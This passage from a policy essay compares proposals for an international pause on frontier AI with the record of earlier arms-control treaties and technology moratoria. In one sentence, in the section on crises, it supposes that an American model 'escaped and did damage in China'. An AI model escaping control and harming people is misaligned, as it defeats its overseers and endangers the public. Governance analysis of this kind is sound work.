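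### Now or at the last moment?

The AI Futures Project has since called for an earlier start than the one in its own story. Lifland (2026) wrote on December 1, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international deal, either Plan A or something like MIRI's draft. If they failed, and only if China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland was answering Amodei, who rejects a pause. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China can provide.

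Four months earlier, the same group's *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) made a good argument for slowing down late in the automation of AI research, when safety research can gain from stronger models and haste is more dangerous. It proposed a full pause only as a stopgap until regulators had better tools, and governments might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away. An early pause is compatible with this later slowdown if the pause is a way to start negotiations and the slowdown is what the negotiators agree on.

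Alexander would also prefer a global pause, ideally one lasting decades. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends a fallback in case the world cannot arrange one. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that a company or employee who thinks AI development is reckless should simply stop. Alexander instead wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead. When superintelligence is close, they would agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over the next company. A six-month lead would give them six months for alignment research, helped by models on the brink of superintelligence.

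In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that a company can have such a lead only if it races now. He writes that in practice the careful version of the plan and the openly nationalist one "amount to basically the exact same thing". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it may seem.

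*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) offers the most useful reply to Alexander's case against stopping for good. It describes a compromise in which a company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead but could keep the rest for later. Alexander's case does not apply to a limited pause of this kind. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the condition held, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

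Much of this dispute is about pauses that only the leaders observe. If a company with a six-month lead pauses for three months while its rivals continue, it has three months of lead left, so the timing of its pause matters a great deal. If its rivals pause too, it keeps its lead, and an early pause need not rule out a later one. An international pause has other drawbacks, since every extra year gives the parties more time to quarrel or cheat.

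A government that waits until the last moment to pause also has to know when that moment is. If it had planned to pause six months before the median date for an Automated Coder, it would have had about a 27 percent chance of being too late, based on the lognormal curve fitted to Kokotajlo's August forecast. It would do better to act on measured capability than on a date, provided it trusted the measurements and was ready to act on them quickly.

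### What happens to the chips?

The compute-overhang objection, raised in the 2023 debate over the six-month pause, is stronger against a long pause. Factories would add to the stockpile of chips for years, so capabilities would jump further when the pause ended. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the 2029 deal collapsed, companies might resume the race with 10 to 100 times as much compute as they had when they stopped.

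The size of the jump depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If compute kept growing during the pause by half an order of magnitude a year, as training runs did in Aschenbrenner's account, developers would have less than twice as much compute after six months, ten times as much after two years, and a hundred times as much after four. The real figures might be lower, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. But in Plan A, the economy grows so fast on existing AI that demand for chips stays enormous.

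Plan A proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. Each government would hold a kill switch for the data centers its rival built after the deal, or the two would build in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new compute without attacking its territory, which would return both to roughly where they were in 2029. This is a reasonable answer to a sudden collapse, but both governments would have to give a rival the power to destroy some of their most valuable property, and a country about to break the deal would have a strong reason to disable the switch first.

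Making fewer chips is simpler. Sanders's data center bill would have that effect in the United States, as would the proposal from Plan A's readers to limit the supply of compute. MIRI's draft lets chip factories keep running under supervision, but its restrictions on research into better chips would slow growth in compute.

None of this is needed if a pause ends gradually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines governments raising the limit on training compute in steps. The stockpile would then matter little, because nobody could use all of it in one run. The steps work only while the agreement holds, so they protect against a badly planned ending but not a breakdown.

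Companies can also accumulate more than chips during a pause. The AI Futures Project notes that if a pause were enforced by making companies use all their compute to serve customers, engineers would still find ways to run models more cheaply, and companies might generate training data for later use.

### Who decides when it is over?

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined the exit terms of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties sets criteria for ending it entirely once it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave before then. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for instance, ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, and either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

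That may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, which few people hope to build freely one day, but most supporters of an AI pause want development to resume. Finke therefore compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. He asks, in descending order of importance, whether each condition tracks the real danger, leaves states enough sovereignty, is easy to verify and has worked before.

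A pause could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date would bear no relation to whether AI had become safe. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse would also spend its last years preparing to develop AI as fast as possible afterward. If a council of experts decided when to end the pause, it could judge the danger more accurately, but governments would hesitate to let it overrule them. Governments could also end the pause after a long period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted it to continue could cause an accident, and safe experience with limited models is little evidence that stronger ones would be safe. MIRI's team wants several conditions met together, including an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision.

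Nobody can yet write a good test for when to end a pause, so Finke would start the pause without one. The limits would apply for five years, while the parties set up a new organization to propose the conditions for restarting. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. He takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose signatories did not know what measures they needed and agreed to find out. They postponed restrictions in the meantime, but AI moves too fast for that, so Finke would impose restrictions first and postpone only the rules for lifting them. The parties would have to approve those rules, because he expects some governments to worry much more than others and thinks an organization acting alone might be too strict or too lax.

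Under Finke's proposal, if the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the pause by two more or end it. A government that wanted to resume could apparently end the pause by refusing both the conditions and the extension. MIRI's draft keeps the limits in place until the parties agree to change them, with a review conference every three years, and Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Governments would commit to much less under Finke's proposal, so they might sign it sooner, but a pause that began at the end of 2028 might run out at the end of 2033.

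Some people worry more that a pause would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers that risk low, writing that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, "you're probably not going to forget about it".

Finke would also let a state withdraw early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began would be free to resume training by the time the newcomer could start, and could stay ahead. Four months' notice is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could realistically catch up,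 Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the other members may use that time to make sure the departing state cannot build superintelligence. Under that rule, a signatory in Finke's example would still be bound for eight months after the newcomer's data center was ready. MIRI's coalition would try to prevent that by stopping the newcomer, first with sanctions and then with force if necessary. A short notice period makes sense if the members cannot stop the newcomer. But it also applies if the United States or China leaves, and the other would then have only four months to persuade it to stay or prepare to race.

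## How quickly have rival states made treaties?

A government that started from MIRI's draft or Finke's proposal would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify an agreement with its rivals. Rival powers have done all three in as little as three months. More often, they have argued for years over one or two central questions before they made progress on a draft, so the measured length of a negotiation depends heavily on which start date is used.

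### Thirteen agreements

In the table below, "first serious talks" means the first sustained negotiations between governments on the subject. The final negotiation starts when the round that produced the text opened. If talks had never stopped, it starts when the main parties settled the dispute that was delaying the talks. The last two columns count calendar months from the start of the final negotiation.

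| Agreement | First serious talks | Final negotiation | Signature | Entry into force | Months to signature | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests, except underground) | Oct 1958 | Jul 1963 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 1 | 3 |
| Early Notification Convention (nuclear accidents) | Jun 1982 | Jul 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 | 2 | 3 |
| SALT I (US and Soviet missiles and missile defenses) | Nov 1969 | May 1971 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 12 | 17 |
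| New START (US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons) | Apr 2009 | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 11 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | Jan 1982 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 | 25 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | Dec 2008 | Aug 2010 | 7 | 27 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Aug 1965 | Aug 1967 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 11 | 31 |
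| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | Nov 1981 | Mar 1985 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 33 | 39 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | May 1991 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 20 | 71 |
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | Jun 1982 | Mar 1985 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 76 | 117 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests) | Oct 1958 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Not in force | 32 | – |
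| Council of Europe AI convention | Nov 2019 | Apr 2022 | Sep 2024 | Not within a year of signature | 29 | More than 41 |
| WHO pandemic agreement | Dec 2021 | Feb 2022 | May 2025 (adoption only) | Not in force | 39 | – |

The choice of starting dates involves some judgment. SALT I's time to entry into force would be 35 months instead of 17 if counted from the opening of talks in November 1969. The INF Treaty's would be 16 months instead of 39 if counted from February 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also restrict American missile defenses.

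This is how many of the thirteen agreements would have fitted into the two-year window (25 months) and the three-year window (37 months):

| Interval | Within 25 months | Within 37 months |
|---|---|---|
| First serious talks to signature | 2 | 4 |
| First serious talks to entry into force | 1 | 2 |
| Final negotiation to signature | 8 | 11 |
| Final negotiation to entry into force | 5 | 7 |

Governments usually sign within two years of starting the final negotiation, and about half the agreements are in force within three. But only New START and SALT I went from first talks to entry into force within three years, and New START replaced START I, whose negotiation had begun in 1982.

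Based on these paces, the next table shows the latest month in which the United States and China could begin a final negotiation and still have a pause treaty in force by the end of each window.

| Pace | Latest start for the end of 2028 | Latest start for the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| SALT I | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| New START | March 2027 | March 2028 |
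| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Already past | May 2027 |
| INF Treaty | Already past | Already past |

If the governments moved at the pace of the two US-Russian treaties that took a middling amount of time, they would have to settle their main differences by the spring or summer of 2027 to meet the two-year window, or a year later to meet the three-year one.

### Ten days in Moscow

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. They stopped testing for most of the next three years but could not agree on how to police a permanent ban. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would be spies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty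 Turns 50*, the Soviet government eventually offered two or three inspections at most, but the Americans wanted more.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again for a test ban. The following spring, Khrushchev accepted an American and British proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow. Kennedy announced the meeting on June 10, 1963, and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On July 2, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, but he also dropped his demand that a ban cover every kind of test. The Western governments had long favored a ban that exempted underground tests as a fallback, according to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy.

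This change removed the main obstacle, on-site inspection, because each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water from outside the other's territory. The treaty took 87 days from the start of talks to entry into force. Talks opened on July 15, and the negotiators initialed the text on July 25. They signed it on August 5, the Senate approved it on September 24, and it entered into force on October 10, as the National Archives record.

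Both governments had other reasons to hurry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks includes a prediction that Khrushchev would use the treaty to isolate China, which refused to join. Neither side had to stop developing weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the treaty aided the arms race by making underground tests routine. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

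Negotiators could take the same shortcut with AI by limiting large training runs in known data centers and leaving out restrictions on algorithm research, the hardest part of MIRI's draft to enforce. Companies would then put more effort into algorithms, much as the superpowers moved their tests underground, and more efficient training would soon make the limit less effective. Such an agreement would slow development for a year or two at best. It would make sense as a stopgap if the parties used the time to negotiate the restrictions on algorithm research. The superpowers failed to use the time after 1963 in this way, and a treaty banning underground tests came only in 1996.

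### Six months after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. No treaty required the Soviet government to warn anyone, and it admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On May 21, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to write such a treaty. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on July 21 and finished two conventions by August 15, one on notification and one on assistance, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on September 26. The notification convention entered into force on October 27, six months after the accident.

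The experts had much of the convention's content ready before Chernobyl. An IAEA group had recommended arrangements for accidents that cross borders in June 1982, and a second group, including American and Soviet experts, worked out the details in May 1984. The resulting IAEA *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) were voluntary. Under them, a government should report which facility was involved, the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, and any protective measures. A year later, after Chernobyl, the convention made nearly the same list mandatory.

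The obligation was also small. A state had to send a warning and answer questions, but it did not have to close a reactor or admit an inspector. Even so, the experts nearly failed to agree on which accidents to include. The American delegate told the final session that until the previous day he had been instructed to oppose any mention of nuclear weapons. The experts compromised on an article saying that states "may" report other accidents, and the American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts said their governments would do so voluntarily. The Italian expert still refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope, and the French expert maintained that a state could withhold information if its national security was at stake.

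The rules for entry into force were equally easy to meet. The convention would take effect thirty days after three states consented to it. States could also apply it provisionally before then, and by October 2 the IAEA's director general was circulating *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986).

The closest equivalent in AI would be a duty to report serious accidents or large training runs. Governments could probably agree on that within months of a frightening incident. MIRI's staged plan includes advance notice of major training runs. Such reports would help inspectors later, but they would not stop anyone from training a model.

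### Few producers and a ready substitute

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to do much more than give a warning. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals that companies sold for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

The final negotiation of the Montreal Protocol took nine months, after thirteen years of preparation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments began formal talks in January 1982, and in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, the framework agreement that Finke takes as a model. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol before researchers had established that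 CFCs caused the hole, so the negotiators acted on strong suspicion rather than proof.

Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had long opposed regulation, but it expected to profit from substitutes and supported international limits in 1986. With an American producer in favor, the Reagan administration could support a strong treaty at little cost to its own industry.

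The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, so a producer outside the treaty would lose its best customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. To keep the treaty from taking effect without the largest consumers, the negotiators required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. The parties later tightened the limits repeatedly and have now phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

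Advanced AI chips resemble CFCs in having few producers, and a coalition could refuse to sell them to countries that didn't join. But the economics of a pause are much less favorable than those of phasing out CFCs. Aaron Scher of MIRI pointed out in August 2025 that the CFC market had been worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Those figures compare the size of a market with the value of a company. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) puts the real gap at about thirtyfold. The lack of a substitute is probably a bigger problem. DuPont could sell other refrigerants instead of CFCs, but an AI company that stops at today's models has nothing to offer investors in place of the next generation. Existing models and specialized tools would still earn money under a pause, which would offset part of the loss.

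### What made the fast ones fast?

Small groups generally negotiate faster, but not always. Trade talks take significantly longer when more countries take part. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to reach and sign START I. The treaty did not enter into force for more than three years after that, because the Soviet Union broke up and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to join as well. The INF talks between the same two countries stopped for more than a year when the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983. By contrast, 62 states drafted the Early Notification Convention in less than four weeks.

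Who makes the first proposal may matter more. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 negotiations and found that when an international organization proposed the agreement, security talks lasted longer and talks on other subjects went faster. Washington and Beijing would treat a pause as a security matter, so they might reach agreement faster by starting between themselves than at the United Nations. The finding is a correlation, though, and international organizations may simply take up security problems that governments have already failed to solve.

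Earlier groundwork shortened the final stage of all the fastest agreements. New START's negotiators, for example, could borrow definitions and inspection procedures from START I. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had more groundwork than any of them, including decades of seismic research and several rounds of earlier talks, but its final negotiation still took 32 months. Thirty years after signature it is not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China are among the 44, and both signed in 1996 but have not ratified.

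Shocks have an even more mixed record. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, and the pandemic agreement still took 39 months to negotiate. It then could not open for signature until governments agreed on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous germs.

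In March 2026, researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, compared three crises to find out why some lead to international rules. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments strengthened bank regulation worldwide. All the major economies had suffered, officials understood how the losses had spread, and central banks already had the authority to act. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but it led to hardly any international rules because no institution had the job of making them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments quarreled over where the virus had come from and who was to blame.

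An AI disaster could easily divide governments, as the pandemic did. If an American model escaped and did damage in China, the two governments might not agree on what had happened, and the Chinese government might conclude that it needed stronger models of its own. Chernobyl spurred agreement partly because nobody could doubt which reactor had exploded, and partly because no country thought it could gain from another accident.

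Treaties that require little of states can also be slow. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies and exempts national security, but it took 29 months to reach signature. The pandemic agreement leaves countries in full control of their own health policies, yet it took even longer. Both cases suggest that governments move quickly when they badly want an agreement, regardless of how much it requires of them.

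Between 1976 and 2020, states took longer to join multilateral disarmament treaties when the treaty bound them tightly and when they were engaged in a rivalry, according to *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025). They joined faster when the treaty's terms were precise and when it gave powers to an outside body. A pause would involve both tight obligations and rivalry, but a numerical limit on training and an independent inspectorate might reduce the delay.

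Intrusive inspections seem to deter few governments from ratifying arms control agreements. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements to find out why some states sign but don't ratify. Neither intrusive verification nor the number of parties had a statistically significant effect, and the gap between signatures and ratifications was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification. The researchers think domestic politics is the likelier cause. In the United States, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. In China, delays seem to come more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

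These results concern agreements that states had already signed. Before signature, a dispute over inspections can stall negotiations, as it did from 1958 to 1963. Negotiators have resolved such disputes either by leaving out what they could not check or by using methods that already worked. The parties to SALT I, for example, relied on spy satellites to count missile launchers. New agreements with independent inspection have also become rare. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, counted 17 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of two from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

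Negotiators can also reach agreement faster by limiting how long a treaty lasts. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or that the parties otherwise expected to be short. Governments bargain harder over terms that may bind them for decades. Some of the difference may arise because governments prefer temporary deals for easier problems. Still, if the main aim is to start a pause by 2028, the finding favors Finke's five-year limit over MIRI's open-ended treaty.

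In the fast cases, leaders had usually settled the main question before the final drafting began. Khrushchev gave up on a complete test ban two weeks before the Moscow talks. The American and Russian presidents agreed on the aims of New START in April 2009, and their negotiators finished in a year. The INF Treaty was ready for signature within ten months of Gorbachev's concession in February 1987. President George H. W. Bush dropped the American claim to keep some chemical weapons in May 1991, and negotiators had a complete text sixteen months later. A year or so is therefore a reasonable estimate for finishing the text once leaders have made this kind of decision, but the record gives no upper limit on how long they may take to make it.

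Ratification can be quick once a treaty is signed if the US president makes it a priority. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after signature, the INF Treaty in under six months and New START in less than nine. Presidents take about two years to send an ordinary multilateral treaty to the Senate, and ratification takes about two more. Governments can also act before a treaty binds them. The United States passed a law to carry out the 1996 WIPO copyright treaties less than two years after they were adopted and more than three years before they entered into force.

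### Negotiations that failed

The table includes only negotiations that produced an agreement, which makes treaty-making look easier than it is. A list compiled in 2010 by KEI, a campaign group on intellectual property, has the same problem. KEI was arguing for a treaty to give blind people better access to books, and wanted to show that treaties need not take forever. Nine of the list's sixteen entries took less than two years to negotiate, and none took more than four. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay had formally proposed the treaty for blind people in May 2009, and governments adopted it in June 2013, which would have made it the slowest entry on the list.

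The Baruch Plan is the failed attempt that most resembles an AI pause. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous use of atomic energy. The authority would inspect all countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

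Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks before discussing controls. The Americans would not disarm without controls in place, and the Soviet government would not open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs, or give up its veto in the Security Council. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet agreement. The commission gave up in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech.

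The governments had about three years, and they spent them disagreeing about whether to halt or inspect first. American and Chinese negotiators could easily get stuck on the same question. The Chinese government might ask American companies to stop training before it let anyone count its chips, and the American government might refuse to give up its lead until it had seen the count. But the two sides could halt and inspect in small matched steps, as MIRI's plan suggests, which gives them an advantage over their predecessors. A company can restart training within days, whereas rebuilding dismantled bombs takes much longer.

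Other long-running talks have produced no treaty. Governments have wanted to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons since 1993, but they have barely begun. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after six years. Discussions on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have produced no binding rules. According to Wan and colleagues, the states most active in developing these weapons are doing much of the blocking. With these three cases and the Baruch Plan added, the table has seventeen attempts, two of which went from first serious talks to entry into force within 37 months. A complete list of failures would lower the share that moved this quickly.

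The table may also make treaties look slower than they need to be. Most of these governments had no deadline, so they may have taken longer than necessary. The 38 years between the first test-ban talks and the Comprehensive Test Ban include long periods when nobody was negotiating. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both believed they had two years, they would presumably work more like Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1963.

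The best example of negotiating to a deadline is the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2007, a group of states left the UN talks on conventional weapons, where any country could block a decision, and began the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal before they started, gave themselves two years, allowed votes and let campaign groups take part. They signed the convention after 22 months, and 111 states have joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, arguing that standards tend to spread. A pause on frontier AI could not wait for standards to spread, because nearly all the companies it would have to stop are in the United States and China.

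## How long did earlier pauses on technology last?

Governments and scientists have started pauses much faster than they have made treaties. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons about ten weeks after an American offer. In 2012, flu researchers halted a disputed kind of experiment a month after an American advisory board objected to publishing the results. The pauses most similar to the one proposed for AI lasted from seven months to nearly fifteen years.

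### Thirty-four months without nuclear tests

By 1958, fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world. At the end of March, the Soviet government announced it would stop testing on its own, which put pressure on the American and British governments to follow. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union also stopped. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October.

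The countries never signed an agreement to stop testing. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November 1958. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said this released the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but he kept to the offer. Time reported that in 1959 the American and British governments extended the halt to the end of December, and that the Soviet government promised not to test again until another country did. When the extension ran out, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume but promised to announce any resumption first. The moratorium depended on this promise and the Soviet one for its remaining twenty months.

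There were no inspections either, so small underground tests might have gone unnoticed. By the summer of 1961, some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Meanwhile, American laboratories were secretly running very small nuclear safety experiments, which the government had ruled were not weapon tests, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987).

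The Soviet Union halted nuclear testing for 34 months before resuming on September 1, 1961. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists on July 10 that he would resume testing that fall, and Moscow announced the decision on August 30. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev told him to stay out of politics. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) attributes the decision mainly to the crisis over Berlin and to Khrushchev's wish to look tough to Kennedy, whom he thought weak. Khrushchev later blamed pressure from his scientists and generals. A Soviet negotiator said that the United States was ahead in weapons and the Soviet Union could not let it stay ahead.

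The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in the next two months. One was the largest nuclear explosion ever, about 50 megatons, from a bomb that Sakharov's team had designed and built in roughly four months. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but needed until late April 1962 to begin a new atmospheric series. In a televised address that March, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected another moratorium in which the United States would stay ready to test, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Los Alamos had lost much of its testing expertise to other work within the moratorium's first year, according to Thorn and Westervelt. Kennedy's *Statement by the President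 on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) again ruled out an indefinite moratorium.

The burst of testing after the moratorium more than made up for the tests the moratorium had prevented. The three countries had carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. At that rate, they would have conducted about 110 in the 34 months of the moratorium. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the two superpowers conducted more than 200 tests by the end of 1962. The comparison is rough, because the later figure includes underground tests and the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have encouraged testing anyway. Still, it gives some support to the fear that AI companies would rush ahead when a pause ended.

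The moratorium slowed warhead design, Wellerstein notes, though both stockpiles kept growing. It also gave negotiators time to work on the issues they settled in the Partial Test Ban of 1963. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found that British ministers were very reluctant to resume testing, and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. In Washington, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already pressing for new tests when Kennedy took office.

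### The battleship holiday

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, asked the main naval powers to build no battleships for ten years and to scrap those under construction. He also proposed fixing the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Countries then judged a navy mainly by its battleships, and all three were planning more of them. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy on February 6, 1922, less than three months after Hughes spoke. American shipyards stopped work on their unfinished battleships two days later, although the treaty did not enter into force until August 1923.

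The bargain suited all three governments. President Harding needed a success to reassert his leadership, and finance ministers everywhere wanted to spend less. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because the treaty would also shrink the American one. In return for the lower ratio, Japan won a freeze on fortifying Pacific island bases, which would make it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan.

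The treaty provided for no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for battleships, which took years to build in yards that foreign attachés and journalists could watch. Cheating on a ship's weight was easier, and Italy, for one, built cruisers more than a thousand tons over the limit. The halt on new battleships held. After Britain began two in 1922 that the treaty specifically allowed, none of the three largest navies began another until 1937. The treaty also allowed France and Italy some new tonnage, which they used in the 1930s. The 1930 London Naval Treaty postponed replacement battleships until the end of 1936, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

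Competition moved to other types of ship. The treaty capped the size of cruisers, destroyers and submarines but not their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. In 1925, the head of the American navy recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft and cruisers of the largest permitted size. The treaty limited carrier tonnage but let its members convert some of the hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan turned four of these hulls into large carriers, all of which fought in the Second World War. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, and the three main powers did not limit the number of cruisers until 1930, eight years after the original treaty.

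The 1930 deal also strengthened the treaty's opponents in Japan. It gave the Japanese navy 69.75 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Admirals who opposed the limits drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of talks on a successor. The treaty lapsed at the end of that year, almost fifteen years after it was signed.

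In the 1920s, politicians had thought that cutting spending on warships would make their countries richer, but in the depression of the 1930s they found that building warships revived the economy. The American and British governments also believed they would win a naval race, so they did little to save the treaty.

The Washington treaty lasted about five times as long as the test moratorium, although both limited weapons that governments considered vital. The treaty's members had agreed on a ratio, could see one another's battleships, and could not leave before the end of 1936, whereas Khrushchev could end the moratorium in 1961 with two days' warning. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason an AI agreement might omit an early-withdrawal clause. But a long minimum term helped only while the governments wanted the treaty, and Japan began planning for the end of the limits well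 before they expired.

### When biologists stopped their own experiments

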